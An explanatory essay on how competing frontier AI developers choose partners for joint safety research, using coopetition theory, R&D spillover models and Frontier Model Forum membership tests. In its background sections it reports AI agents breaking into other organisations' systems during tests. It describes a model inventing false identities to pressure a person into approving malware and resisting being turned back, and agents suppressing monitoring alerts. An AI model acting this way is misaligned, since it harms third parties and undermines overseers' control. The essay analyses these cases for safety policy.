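# Choosing partners for joint safety research among competing AI developers

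## What rival AI developers share, and in what arrangements

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest current capability. At the end of 2026, the best-known are American: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, whose DeepMind laboratory builds the Gemini models; Meta, which makes the Muse models; and Elon Musk's xAI, part of his rocket company SpaceX. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada also build large models, as do several Chinese companies whose "open-weight" models anyone can download and run. All of these companies compete, but some also cooperate on safety, and a developer that wants to join them has to choose partners from among its competitors.

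The choice became pressing in 2026. Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that AI agents, programs in which a model takes many steps on its own, had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). The best-known case is the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Musk backed him, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). But Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg rejected industry-wide coordination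 on safety standards, as ETV Bharat reported in *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

### What they compete for

AI developers compete for investment and customers. California drew $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The companies' customers are less secure than one would expect from such sums. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware, for *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, that these companies "don't have huge moats", however many users they have signed up. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, estimated in September that the leading closed American models were only a little over four months ahead of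 their open-weight competitors. Being first therefore matters a good deal, and a company that holds a model back for two months of extra testing gives up nearly half its lead.

Developers also compete for skilled staff and computing power, and safety work needs both. When Hassabis proposed an industry-wide testing body in July, he wrote that it would need substantial funding to "attract world-class technical talent and provide the necessary compute resources". Engineers working on a joint test have less time to build the next model. Staff also take what they know with them when they move between rivals. Jacob Coxon, for example, worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic.

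### What they share

For safety purposes developers share research, red-team findings and evaluation infrastructure.

Research here means methods and results that bear on how models behave and how people can control them. For years, developers have monitored models by reading their "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI found that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra, launched in September 2026, was harder to monitor than that of the previous model, according to Tom's Hardware. Other developers can look for the same change in their own models without access to Astra. Companies can share much of their research without a partner by publishing it.

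A red-team finding is a weakness found by deliberately trying to make a model or its safeguards fail. A simple example is a prompt that gets a chatbot to give instructions it should refuse to give. A more elaborate example comes from a test of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The testers told the model to break into a simulated network. When its first attempts failed, it invented false identities and used them to press a real person to approve malware. According to the Associated Press, it was very hard to turn back even after Anthropic told it that it was dealing with real developers. Any rival with a similarly capable model would want to know this before running a similar test, but criminals would want to know it too, so developers cannot treat such findings like ordinary research.

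Evaluation infrastructure is the software, test environments, datasets and secure access that testers need. It includes sealed-off practice networks, where a model can attempt a break-in without reaching the internet. These networks are easy to set up incorrectly, and although sharing them saves resources, it also spreads the mistakes. A startup called Irregular ran the tests in which Google's and Meta's models escaped. Irregular's spokesperson said that Meta's case involved a problem with the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. A prompt private warning might have prevented Meta's case, but the week is the time between the two announcements, and Meta's model may have escaped long before anyone knew enough to warn the company.

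### Coopetition

Management scholars use the term "coopetition" for cooperation on some activities between firms that compete on others. Adam Brandenburger and Barry Nalebuff popularized the word in a 1996 book. In an interview with Big Think, Nalebuff discussed the idea that people "cooperate to create a pie, then compete to divide it". *The Rules of Co-opetition* (Brandenburger and Nalebuff, 2020) gives several reasons why competitors cooperate. They may want to avoid paying twice for the same work, or face a project too big or too risky for one company. Each may be better at something the other needs. Even if only one side has a skill to offer, sharing it at the right price may be worthwhile. For example, *The State*, a newspaper in Columbia, South Carolina, owned presses large enough for its bulky Sunday edition, and some of them stood idle for most of the week. *USA Today* had no weekend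 edition, so *The State* printed it on weekdays while the two continued to compete for readers and advertisers.

Brandenburger and Nalebuff used "coopetition" broadly, for dealings with suppliers and customers as well as rivals. Maria Bengtsson and Sören Kock (2000) limited it to competitors, whose relationship combines hostility over conflicting interests with friendliness over common ones. Walley's *Coopetition* quotes a later version of their definition: "a situation where competitors simultaneously cooperate and compete with each other". Only this narrower sense fits two developers that test each other's models. Bengtsson and Kock's earlier study of two manufacturing industries, *Cooperation and competition in relationships between competitors in business networks* (1999), found that one firm can compete with some rivals, cooperate with others, merely coexist with others, and both compete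 and cooperate with the rest. Relationships between AI developers vary in the same way. OpenAI competes equally hard with Meta and Anthropic, but it shares little with Meta and has run safety tests with Anthropic.

Joint work is difficult because partners create value together and then each try to capture it for themselves. *Striking the right balance in tension management*, a paper on small and medium-sized firms, describes two ways to manage this tension. Managers can separate cooperative work from competitive work, in time or in place, or try to handle both together. AI developers can only partly separate the two by letting their safety teams talk and keeping their sales teams away, because they also use safety to sell their models. OpenAI, for example, launched Astra as its most capable and best-aligned model, "aligned" meaning that a model does what its developers intend. When companies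 advertise safety, they can also use a finding about a rival's model in a sales pitch.

### Forms of cooperation, and what partners risk

An alliance is an agreement between independent firms to work together, with or without shared ownership. OpenAI and Anthropic formed a very light one in 2025, when they tested each other's models in a joint evaluation without creating a new organisation. In a joint venture, the partners create and jointly own a separate organisation. Industry bodies can be harder to classify. The Frontier Model Forum, founded in 2023, is a non-profit that large developers fund, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning another body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

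Rival AI developers also sign common pledges. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a White House accord and agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere signed a "Paris call" in November, but Google and Meta did not, as BetaKit reported in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. A company can keep such pledges without telling its competitors anything, so signing the same one is weak evidence that two companies could work together.

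Partners fit well if they are complementary, meaning each has what the other lacks, and compatible, meaning they can work together. A developer that is good at hacking tests and one that is good at reading models' reasoning are complementary. But if the first insists on testing unreleased models and the second never gives outsiders access to them, they are not compatible, and their skills will not help much. Trust, which is separate from fit, is a developer's willingness to be exposed to a partner's choices because it expects the partner not to take advantage.

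The knowledge that developers share is most of what a partner can exploit. Spillover is the part of one firm's research that benefits another firm without payment. In safety work it is often the whole purpose, as when OpenAI publishes a result and Google acts on it. Leakage occurs when commercially valuable knowledge reaches a partner that was not meant to have it. Deeper tests create more opportunity for leakage because they require more access. In November OpenAI agreed to give outside assessors model checkpoints (saved copies of a model at stages of its training), source code, training data and monitoring systems, as each test required, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These materials could save a competitor a great deal of work. The recipients, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, are third-party evaluators, which test models and do not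 compete with the developers.

### Why a rival's failure matters, and why firms still hold back

The first reason for Anthropic to care whether OpenAI's safeguards work is public safety. An agent that breaks into a hospital or a power company does the same harm whoever built it, and a developer's own staff and customers could be among those harmed.

The second answer is that governments tend to regulate industries, not single companies. On 18 June an OpenAI agent got into a web portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal held only aggregate figures, and the government said that the agent had reached no personal information. On 10 November the government announced that it would legislate for all frontier AI companies that wish to operate in Australia. They would have to maintain security controls, allow independent evaluation, report incidents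 rapidly and publish their safety frameworks, with "significant penalties" for non-compliance, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Other developers had disclosed break-ins of their own by then, so the Medicare case was probably not the only reason for the plan. But the government published its review of that case on the same day as the plan, which strongly suggests that the two were connected.

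Regulation may not hurt every company equally, though. A fixed cost of compliance weighs least on the largest firms, and Gomez and von Thun suspect this is partly why big developers ask for rules. Some of the damage from an incident also stays with one company. California sued only OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November. An OpenAI spokesperson complained that the state had singled the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

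The third and least certain way one company's accident could hurt another is through loss of confidence. A customer frightened by OpenAI's agents may give up on AI agents altogether, or may just buy Anthropic's. The incidents of 2026 don't show clearly which happens, because four developers had them and disclosed them within about two months. The more of the damage stays with the company that failed, the less reason its rivals have to help it for the sake of a shared reputation.

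Even where the damage does spread, each firm has reason to let others do the work. Suppose, for illustration, that a good test for runaway agents costs 10 to build and would save each of five developers losses of 3. The test would save them 15 in total, but none of them would spend 10 alone to save 3. If they split the bill, each pays 2 and comes out ahead by 1. But any one of them would do better to stay out while the other four pay 2.5 each, because it would still save the full 3. If joining also lets competitors pick up something that costs the firm 1.5, its gain of 1 becomes a loss of 0.5, and it will stay out even if everybody else can be relied on to pay.

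Legal risk also discourages developers from sharing weaknesses. In his complaint, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited OpenAI's report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. No court has yet ruled on his allegations, but a general counsel who reads them will hesitate to let colleagues describe a weakness in writing to a competitor. The law firm Piper Alderman pointed out that Australia's announcement does not address limits on how the authorities may use what companies disclose in incident reports, although the Medicare review recommended exploring protections for those who report.

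### How far the evidence reaches

Most research on alliances between competitors comes from industries such as electronics and biotechnology. Among European biotechnology firms, cooperation with competitors was associated with more new products, and among innovating Dutch firms it was associated with higher productivity. Scholars still disagree about the effects of cooperation between competitors in general, and the results may not carry over to AI safety. Those firms mostly cooperated to make products, so they could measure success by sales. Developers that prevent an accident together have no such measure, and most of the benefit goes to people who are neither their customers nor their shareholders. There are also too few frontier developers for the statistical analysis that is possible with hundreds of biotechnology firms.

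There are only a few recorded cases involving AI itself, and most of the accounts come from the participants. Anthropic found its three break-ins by reviewing more than 141,000 of its own test runs, and nobody outside the company chose what to look for. Outsiders sometimes investigate too. Transluce traced attempts on government websites to agents that appeared to be OpenAI's. But Google did not disclose until September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked, that its model had hacked three companies in May.

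## Deciding whether the work needs a rival

A developer that needs help with a safety problem can publish what it knows, hire a third-party evaluator, go to a government institute or work with a competitor. Unlike evaluators and institutes, a competitor has its own product to improve with what it learns. Close coordination with a competitor also has drawbacks, as Anthropic remarked after its joint evaluation with OpenAI. So a developer should first find out whether one of the other options would be enough.

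### What each route gives and exposes

Publishing takes the least effort and reaches the most people. It is enough when readers can use the result without access to the developer's own model and criminals can't do much with it. A method for monitoring a model's reasoning usually meets both conditions, but a prompt that gets several companies' chatbots to explain how to make nerve gas does not. The drawbacks are that competitors get the result without giving anything in return and that nobody can take a publication back.

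Sharing with a rival and asking for nothing in return can still make sense. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give an example from the Cold War. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons. A developer that can explain a safety method just as easily without revealing anything about its models doesn't need a partner.

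One common argument for working with rivals is that companies keep much of their safety research private because managers worry about helping competitors or alarming the public. A manager who would never publish a paper on catastrophic risks might still let a few other developers read it. The reply is that open release reaches far more people than pairwise projects do. Five developers need ten separate agreements before each has shared with every other, and university researchers, smaller companies and evaluators still get nothing. A company that can share privately also has an easy excuse for not publishing. Private sharing is a gain only for research that the company would otherwise have kept to itself, and outsiders can only guess at the size of that gain because they can't tell how much unpublished safety research the companies hold.

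A third-party evaluator suits a developer that wants someone else to check one of its own models. Evaluators can see things that a competitor never should. OpenAI probably wouldn't give Google the checkpoints and source code that it agreed to give its four outside assessors in November. But an evaluator that depends on developers' fees has a reason to be lenient with them, and a mistake by one contractor, such as Irregular, can affect several clients. Evaluators that work for several developers may know more about how models fail than any single developer does, but they usually can't tell one client what they learned at another.

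Government institutes are most useful where the test itself depends on state secrets. To find out whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, testers need information that a government won't want to give to one company, let alone two. Institutes also work with each other. The American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, before its release. But a developer that works with an institute exposes itself to a state that can regulate or sue it.

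A competitor is worth the trouble when it has something that a developer can't get from anyone else. It may have found a weakness that it won't publish and that its evaluators have promised not to discuss. Its staff may have built safeguards for a model as capable as the developer's own. Some measures also work only if rivals adopt them. An evaluator can find a flaw in Claude, but it can't commit OpenAI to fixing the same flaw in ChatGPT, or to waiting for a test result before a launch.

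### Sorting the work by what it leaks

Bucknall and colleagues wrote about governments, chiefly those of the United States and China, but developers can borrow their method. They consider four risks of any joint project: it may make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, reveal other secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They apply these to four areas of safety work and judge verification and protocols easier to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations. These are reasoned judgements rather than measurements, and the paper does not investigate the size of the benefits in each area.

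Verification here means confirming a claim that somebody has already made. An inspector who asks whether a developer trained its model on a particular dataset learns only yes or no, not everything in the training data. The Open Skies Treaty limited disclosure in a similar way by letting countries fly over each other's territory only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Inspectors may still notice other things, such as a data centre's security systems. Protocols, which are written procedures and standards, reveal little because they mostly codify what everyone involved already knows.

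The risk of sharing infrastructure with a rival depends on what is shared. Inspect, a testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute, reveals almost nothing to a rival. Shared computing power is riskier because a partner can use it to build better models. Evaluations are sensitive mainly because of elicitation, the techniques testers use to get the best performance out of a model. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some of their reasoning models. A rival that learns a new technique like this in a safety test can use it to sell a better model.

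Most of this carries over to companies, since firms that sell to the same customers have at least as much reason as states to avoid improving each other's models. But companies have different secrets to protect. American and Chinese researchers can test models for bias without touching national security, while two companies that run the same test on an unreleased model learn how good it is and perhaps when it will launch. Hacking tests are very difficult for rival states to share, but two companies under the same government can at least ask it for permission. Sabotage is a smaller worry between companies, because a firm that plants a backdoor in a partner's systems can end up in court.

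The results carry over to companies least well for protocols. Joint work on them reveals as little between companies as between states, but competition law applies to companies that agree on common standards. Bucknall and colleagues also warn that both states and companies tend to use standard-setting to advance their own interests, which is essentially Gomez's complaint about a cartel.

The table extends this reasoning to developers, roughly from the least leakage to the most.

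| Safety work | What a competitor could take from it | Lightest route that will usually do |
|---|---|---|
| A common definition of an AI incident | Almost nothing | Publication or an industry body |
| General testing software | Little, if the code is already open | Publication |
| Confirming a claim about training or computing power | A yes or no, plus whatever inspectors happen to see | Evaluator or institute |
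| Tests for bias or false statements | Weak points, and a preview of any unreleased model | Evaluator, or a rival if the models are public |
| A weakness that several companies' models share | A working attack, and material for a sales pitch | Private warning to the rivals affected |
| Tests for help with hacking or weapons | Elicitation techniques and dangerous knowledge | Government institute |
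| Training methods that also improve the product | A commercial advantage | Publication, if the safety gain is worth the lost lead |

An example of the last kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. It makes models safer and improves their performance. The row about shared weaknesses is the clearest case for going to a rival, if the contract limits how the rival may use the warning.

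### What makes a rival likely to cooperate

Even when only a rival would be a suitable partner, it may not cooperate. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) treats safety as a collective action problem, in which developers would all be better off if everyone took care, but each can gain an advantage by taking less. The paper, written while all three were at OpenAI, argues that cooperation is more likely when developers trust each other, gain a lot if everyone cooperates, lose little if they cooperate and others don't, gain little by cheating when others cooperate, and lose a lot if everyone cheats. The paper uses "cooperating" to mean maintaining an acceptable level of spending on safety, but the same reasoning applies to sharing.

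Suppose, for illustration, that two developers have agreed to exchange red-team findings, and each can send either a full report or a trimmed one. If both send full reports, each gains 4. If only one does, it loses 2 and the other gains 3. If both trim, neither gains anything. Let p be the probability that the partner sends a full report. The expected gain is 4p − 2(1 − p) from sending a full report and 3p from trimming, so sending a full report is better only if p is above two thirds. If the partners start with less sensitive findings, so that a developer who sends a full report and receives a trimmed one loses only 1, the threshold falls to one half. This is a good reason to begin with work near the top of the table.

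The gain from cheating matters even more. If it rises from 3 to 3.5, the candid developer has to be more than 80% sure of its partner, and once it reaches 4, no amount of trust is enough. Askell and colleagues argue that close competition raises this gain, because a small advantage matters more when rivals are level. This is a problem in 2026, when even open-weight models are only months behind the leaders. However, developers deal with each other repeatedly, and a company that trims its report this time can expect a trimmed one next time, provided its partner notices. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that it may be unclear whether a company is keeping an agreement, and that a company may fall short without meaning to.

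### Whether joint decisions lead to more research

Rivals that agree to cooperate may end up doing less research than they would have done separately. The standard model of this comes from d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*. Two firms, i and j, make the same product. Firm i's cost per unit is

A − x_i − βx_j

where A is the cost without any research, x_i is the firm's own research and x_j is its rival's. The spillover β, between 0 and 1, is the share of the rival's research that benefits firm i for free. Research costs γx²/2, so doubling it costs four times as much. The price of the product is a − bQ, where Q is the two firms' total output, so the more they sell, the lower the price.

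The firms first choose how much research to do and then how much to produce. In the second step each firm takes the other's output as given and produces

q_i = [(a − A) + (2 − β)x_i + (2β − 1)x_j] / 3b

The important term is (2β − 1), the effect of the rival's research on firm i. It is positive when β is above 0.5, so each firm's research helps the other. When β is below 0.5, it is negative, because firm i gets some of the benefit of the rival's research but loses more from competing with a rival whose costs have fallen.

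If each firm chooses its research separately, to maximise its own profit, each does

x = (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

If they choose research together, to maximise their combined profit, but still compete for customers, each does

x = (a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

The two formulas are the same except that 1 + β has replaced 2 − β, and these are equal when β is 0.5. The table gives the results for a − A = 10, b = 1 and γ = 2.

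| Spillover β | Research per firm, separate | Research per firm, joint | Profit per firm, separate | Profit per firm, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.63 | 1.59 | 12.3 | 13.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 14.8 | 14.8 |
| 0.8 | 1.75 | 3.13 | 16.2 | 17.4 |

(A must be at least about 5.6 in the last row, or costs would fall below zero.) At β = 0.8, a firm deciding alone ignores how its research benefits the other. When the two decide together, they count that benefit, and research rises by nearly 80%. At β = 0.2, a firm deciding alone does research partly to take customers from the other. When the two decide together, they no longer have that reason, and research falls by 40%. Profits rise in both cases, so two developers' enthusiasm for a joint programme doesn't show that the public will get more safety research.

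The model also covers firms that coordinate both research and sales. At β = 0.8, coordinating sales too raises research further, to about 3.8 per firm, but total output falls to 8.4, below the 8.8 the firms would produce without any cooperation. Customers do best when the firms cooperate only on research, which gives a total output of 10.4.

Partners partly choose their own spillover. In a correction to their article, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) point out that general research spills over more than applied development. They add that spillover also depends on the contract, and that β can reach 1 if partners communicate perfectly, for instance in a shared laboratory. With the same numbers as before, two developers that start from a spillover of 0.2 can raise their research from 2.63 to 4 per firm if they share everything (β = 1), or cut it to 1.59 if they only coordinate their budgets.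 A developer therefore has reason to be suspicious of a proposed partnership that has a joint budget but no clear plan for exchanging results.

This is only a rough guide to safety research. In the model, research makes the product cheaper, so the firm earns the money back in sales. Safety research often makes a product more expensive or delays it, and two developers that maximise their combined profit will ignore the benefit to outsiders, as each did alone. The model also assumes that the firms are identical, that research always succeeds and that nobody cheats, and d'Aspremont and Jacquemin called their own analysis "very partial".

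Later work removed some of these assumptions. Belderbos, Carree and colleagues (2004), in *Heterogeneity in R&D cooperation strategies*, review models in which high spillovers make cooperation more profitable but cheating and free-riding more tempting. So the projects that most need cooperation are also the easiest for a partner to exploit. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* lets firms do joint and separate research side by side, as AI developers would. In its two-firm version, joint research makes up 20% to 80% of the total and grows with spillovers, and the information partners share also improves the research they do alone.

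The reasoning behind the threshold is more useful for AI safety than the number 0.5. A method for keeping agents inside a test network helps every developer that learns of it, so developers working alone will probably do too little of this research, and a joint programme should help. But companies might agree to do less of the research that makes one company's model look safer than its competitors'.

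### Whether working with competitors has paid

The evidence from other industries is mixed. *Cooperative R&D and firm performance* (Belderbos, Carree and Lokshin, 2004) compared Dutch firms' research partnerships in 1996 with their growth over the next two years, using a large sample from the 1996 and 1998 innovation surveys. Competitors were the only type of partner associated with faster growth in both labour productivity and sales, per employee, of products that were new to the market. Working with suppliers was associated only with faster productivity growth, and working with universities only with faster growth in sales of new products.

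Nieto and Santamaría (2007), in *The importance of diverse collaborative networks for the novelty of product innovation*, found almost the opposite. They tracked the novelty of Spanish manufacturers' new products over several years. Working with suppliers increased novelty the most, followed by clients and then research organisations, while working with competitors reduced it. The best results came from networks with several types of partner. The two studies measured different things, and a firm can sell more of its new products without those products being especially original, but this may not explain the whole disagreement.

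*Partnering for productivity* (Neubrandt, 2023) compares Hungarian firms that took on research partners with firms that did not, before and after the partnerships began. Working with competitors raised growth in value added (roughly, sales minus the cost of bought-in materials and services) by 5–6%. Working with scientific partners raised growth in total factor productivity, the output a firm gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by 6–8% after four years. These figures deserve less weight than published estimates because they come from a student paper. *The effects of coopetition on the innovation activities and firm performance*, which used the 2012 round of the European innovation survey, also found a positive effect of working with competitors.

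All of these results are hard to interpret because firms choose their partners. A company confident enough to work with a competitor may have been about to grow anyway. In the Dutch data, firms seem to choose rivals more cautiously than other partners. Large firms and firms that spend heavily on research were more likely to cooperate in general, but size and research spending made less difference to cooperation with competitors. Belderbos and colleagues attributed this to worries about who would profit from the results. Universities caused less worry because their projects are more general and further from the market.

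The studies give an AI developer some reason to consider partners other than its rivals, since universities and research organisations did well as partners in the Netherlands, Spain and Hungary, while competitors did well in only two of the three. Adding a rival to its existing partners won't necessarily help. Belderbos, Carree and Lokshin (2006) found in *Complementarity in R&D Cooperation Strategies* that working with several types of partner could raise or lower a firm's productivity, depending on its size and on which types it combined.

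## Screening candidates for fit

A developer looking for a partner among its competitors can start with the companies that already cooperate. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly announced the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 (Google, *Frontier Model Forum*), and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's published admission criteria are a useful first screen. They don't cover how well two companies match, so a developer also needs a way to compare the candidates that pass.

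### What the Forum asks of its members

The Forum is small. Its operating revenue was $3 million in the 2025 financial year, up from $2 million the year before, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). The money comes from members' fees. A board with one representative from each company oversees the executive director, Chris Meserole. Most of the board members work on policy rather than research, so a developer that wants to judge how good a rival's testers are will have to meet them.

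The Forum publishes advice on security, testing and managing severe risks, and it has a policy against lobbying. It also runs the AI Safety Fund, which its founders and several philanthropists set up to pay for outside research. One grant supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measures how well a model can help with practical problems in virus research. Safety teams can use the questions without choosing a partner.

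Members of the Frontier Model Forum must be able to build or deploy frontier models. In 2023 the Forum described these as models that exceed "the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models", which, taken literally, excluded all existing models. The Forum's *Our mission* now defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all other models that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. The comparison can use ordinary benchmarks or tests of dangerous capabilities. The Forum made the definition broad to include more companies that could contribute.

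To pass this screen, a model launched in December 2026 must beat every model that was in wide use in December 2025. The best open-weight models are probably only months behind the leading models, so their makers would pass easily.

Capability is the first of the three tests in the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*. The table's last column adds what a prospective partner would still need to find out.

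| Test | Evidence a company must give | What a partner would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale | Which safety tests its staff are good at |
| Safety record | Public acknowledgement that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society; published guidelines for evaluating and reducing the risks; safety reviews throughout a model's life that may delay or suspend its deployment; support for safety research, including third-party evaluations and independent studies of AI's impact on society | Whether a review has ever stopped a launch |
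| Willingness to contribute | A commitment to take part in workshops and activities, and to fund the Forum's safety work for at least three years | Whether it would assign good engineers to a joint project |

The first test requires members to "develop or deploy" frontier models, whereas the 2023 announcement required them to do both. A cloud company that mainly sells other developers' models could now qualify. It may be very good at catching customers who misuse a model, but it will know less about training a safe one.

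The second test does little to help a developer choose among the members. As the Frontier Model Forum has pointed out, they have all published frameworks for managing severe risks that identify advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The test also assesses procedures more than results. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google were all members when their agents broke into other organisations' systems.

The third test costs little to pass. If the six members paid equal fees, the Forum's 2025 revenue would come to $500,000 each, or $1.5 million over three years, which is a small sum for a frontier developer. Participation in technical work is better evidence. In November 2026 the Forum released a common scale for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* quotes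 executives from five members praising the scale, and those from Amazon and Google say that their companies contributed to it, but it quotes nobody from Meta. One missing quotation proves very little, but given Zuckerberg's opposition to common safety standards, a developer should ask Meta what it is willing to do before relying on its membership.

### Companies outside the Forum

xAI, Mistral, Cohere and the Chinese developers are not members. This is only weak evidence against them as partners, since a company may be absent because it failed a test or because it never applied. In 2026 xAI agreed to let the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test its models before release, as did Google and Microsoft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. So xAI is willing to show unreleased models to some outsiders, though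 a government institute is a very different audience from OpenAI.

Chinese developers face an additional obstacle. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that the three companies use the Forum to exchange information about "adversarial distillation", which means training a model on a competitor's outputs without permission. OpenAI has accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of doing this, and DeepSeek could hardly join a group whose members are trying to catch it. Distillation is also a reason for caution with partners outside China, because a thorough safety test can produce many thousands of outputs that a dishonest partner could train on.

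The Frontier Model Forum may start sharing information with non-members before it admits new members. Its members signed an agreement in 2025 to share information about weaknesses and threats. In its February 2026 *Progress Update*, the Forum said it intended to pilot voluntary sharing with non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies". It did not name the companies or say whether they would have to pass the membership tests. The Forum's *Publications* list, which runs to the end of July 2026, includes no announcement that the pilot has begun or that any company has joined since Amazon and Meta. The pilot could have started without an announcement, but a developer that wants to work with xAI or Mistral should probably approach them directly.

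### Research on fit

J. Michael Geringer's *Strategic Determinants of Partner Selection Criteria in International Joint Ventures* (1991) divides the criteria for choosing a partner into two kinds. Task-related criteria cover what the venture needs to do its job, such as technology, money or access to customers. Partner-related criteria cover whether the companies can work together, including how compatible their managers are and what experience the companies have had with each other. These correspond roughly to complementarity and compatibility.

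Geringer argued that managers choosing a partner give more weight to a task-related criterion if it is critical to the venture's success, if their own company is weak in it, and if the company would find it hard to catch up alone. His data on 90 joint ventures based in developed countries broadly supported this. The study examined how managers choose, so it can't show whether they chose well.

Still, his three conditions help a developer decide what to look for in a partner. Suppose it wants to test whether its agents will try to escape from a practice network. It needs realistic networks, a lot of computing power and people who can interpret the logs. If it already has the computing power and can hire the people in a few months, it gains little from a rival that offers either. A rival that has spent two years building realistic networks would be far more useful.

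Hitoshi Mitsuhashi and Henrich Greve (2009), in *A Matching Theory of Alliance Formation and Organizational Success*, studied alliances in global liner shipping, in which companies run ships on regular routes. Shipping lines that serve different markets are complementary because together they can offer customers more destinations. Compatible resources make a joint service easier to run. They found that lines were more likely to form alliances when they matched in these ways, and that better matches were associated with better performance.

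The shipping evidence is the best here that fit is worth looking for, but it should be applied to AI developers with care. Shipping lines that serve different markets also compete less with each other, whereas frontier developers mostly want the same customers. A match also requires both partners to be willing. A developer with few test environments and no spare engineers may identify excellent candidates, none of which has any reason to accept. Before approaching a rival, a developer should assess itself by the standards the rival is likely to use.

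The right criterion also depends on the project. In *Factors Influencing Partner Selection in Strategic Alliances*, Reshma Shah and Vanitha Swaminathan (2008) compared how much trust, commitment, complementarity and financial payoff influenced managers' judgments of potential partners. They classified alliance projects by how easy it was to interpret the results and manage the process, and found that trust was especially important when both were difficult. This makes sense, because a company that can't measure what its partner has delivered or supervise the work has to rely mostly on trust. Like Geringer, they studied managers' preferences, which may differ from what makes alliances succeed.

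The results of safety work are hard to interpret. If a joint test finds nothing, the model may be safe or the test may be poor. Scores can also stop being informative. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a congressional subcommittee that many models now score so highly on public hacking benchmarks that the results no longer show improvements.

Some joint tests are easier to monitor than others. If a partner agrees to run 5,000 specified prompts, the developer can check its own logs to confirm that it did. If the partner's experts spend two weeks attacking the model however they like, the developer can't easily tell whether they tried hard or withheld their best discovery. The developer can reasonably choose a partner for the first kind of test by how useful its prompts are, but the second kind requires much more trust in the partner, however good its experts are.

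### When the best match is the best copier

The partner best able to use a developer's knowledge may also be the one best able to copy it. In *Swimming with Sharks*, Riitta Katila, Jeff Rosenberger and Kathleen Eisenhardt (2008) studied this problem in investment relationships between young technology companies and established corporations in five American industries over 25 years. A corporation in a related business can offer a young company resources that an ordinary investor can't, but it also knows enough to steal the young company's ideas.

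The young companies took the risk when they needed money or manufacturing that only established corporations could provide. They were also more willing when they could protect themselves through secrecy or timing, for example by waiting until their technology was further along. The study measures which relationships formed but not how often the corporations went on to copy anything, so it can't show that the defences were strong enough.

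AI developers can use both defences. A developer can let a rival question a finished model without explaining how it trained the model. It can also wait until the model is on sale, when the rival could buy access anyway. These precautions protect the developer's secrets, but they may make for a rather poor test, because testing after launch comes too late to prevent harm in the first weeks and some weaknesses are difficult to find without inside knowledge.

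Luis Diestre and Nandini Rajagopalan (2012) considered the same dilemma in *Are All 'Sharks' Dangerous?*, a paper on young biotechnology companies choosing drug companies as research partners. They distinguished a partner's ability to create value with shared knowledge from its ability to take that value for itself. The two often go together because both depend on understanding the science, but a company that assesses them separately may find a partner that is good at creating value and less able to take it.

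For AI safety research, it helps to compare the two companies' models, tests and customers separately. Similar models make a partner's findings more relevant, because a jailbreak that works on one is more likely to work on the other. They also make copying easier, since a training method that suits one company's models will probably suit the other's. Overlapping customers increase the motive to copy. If both companies sell coding agents to banks, a technique that makes an agent 5% more reliable could help one win a contract from the other. If the company that learns the technique sells mainly to consumers, the leak does less damage, at least until that company decides to sell to banks too.

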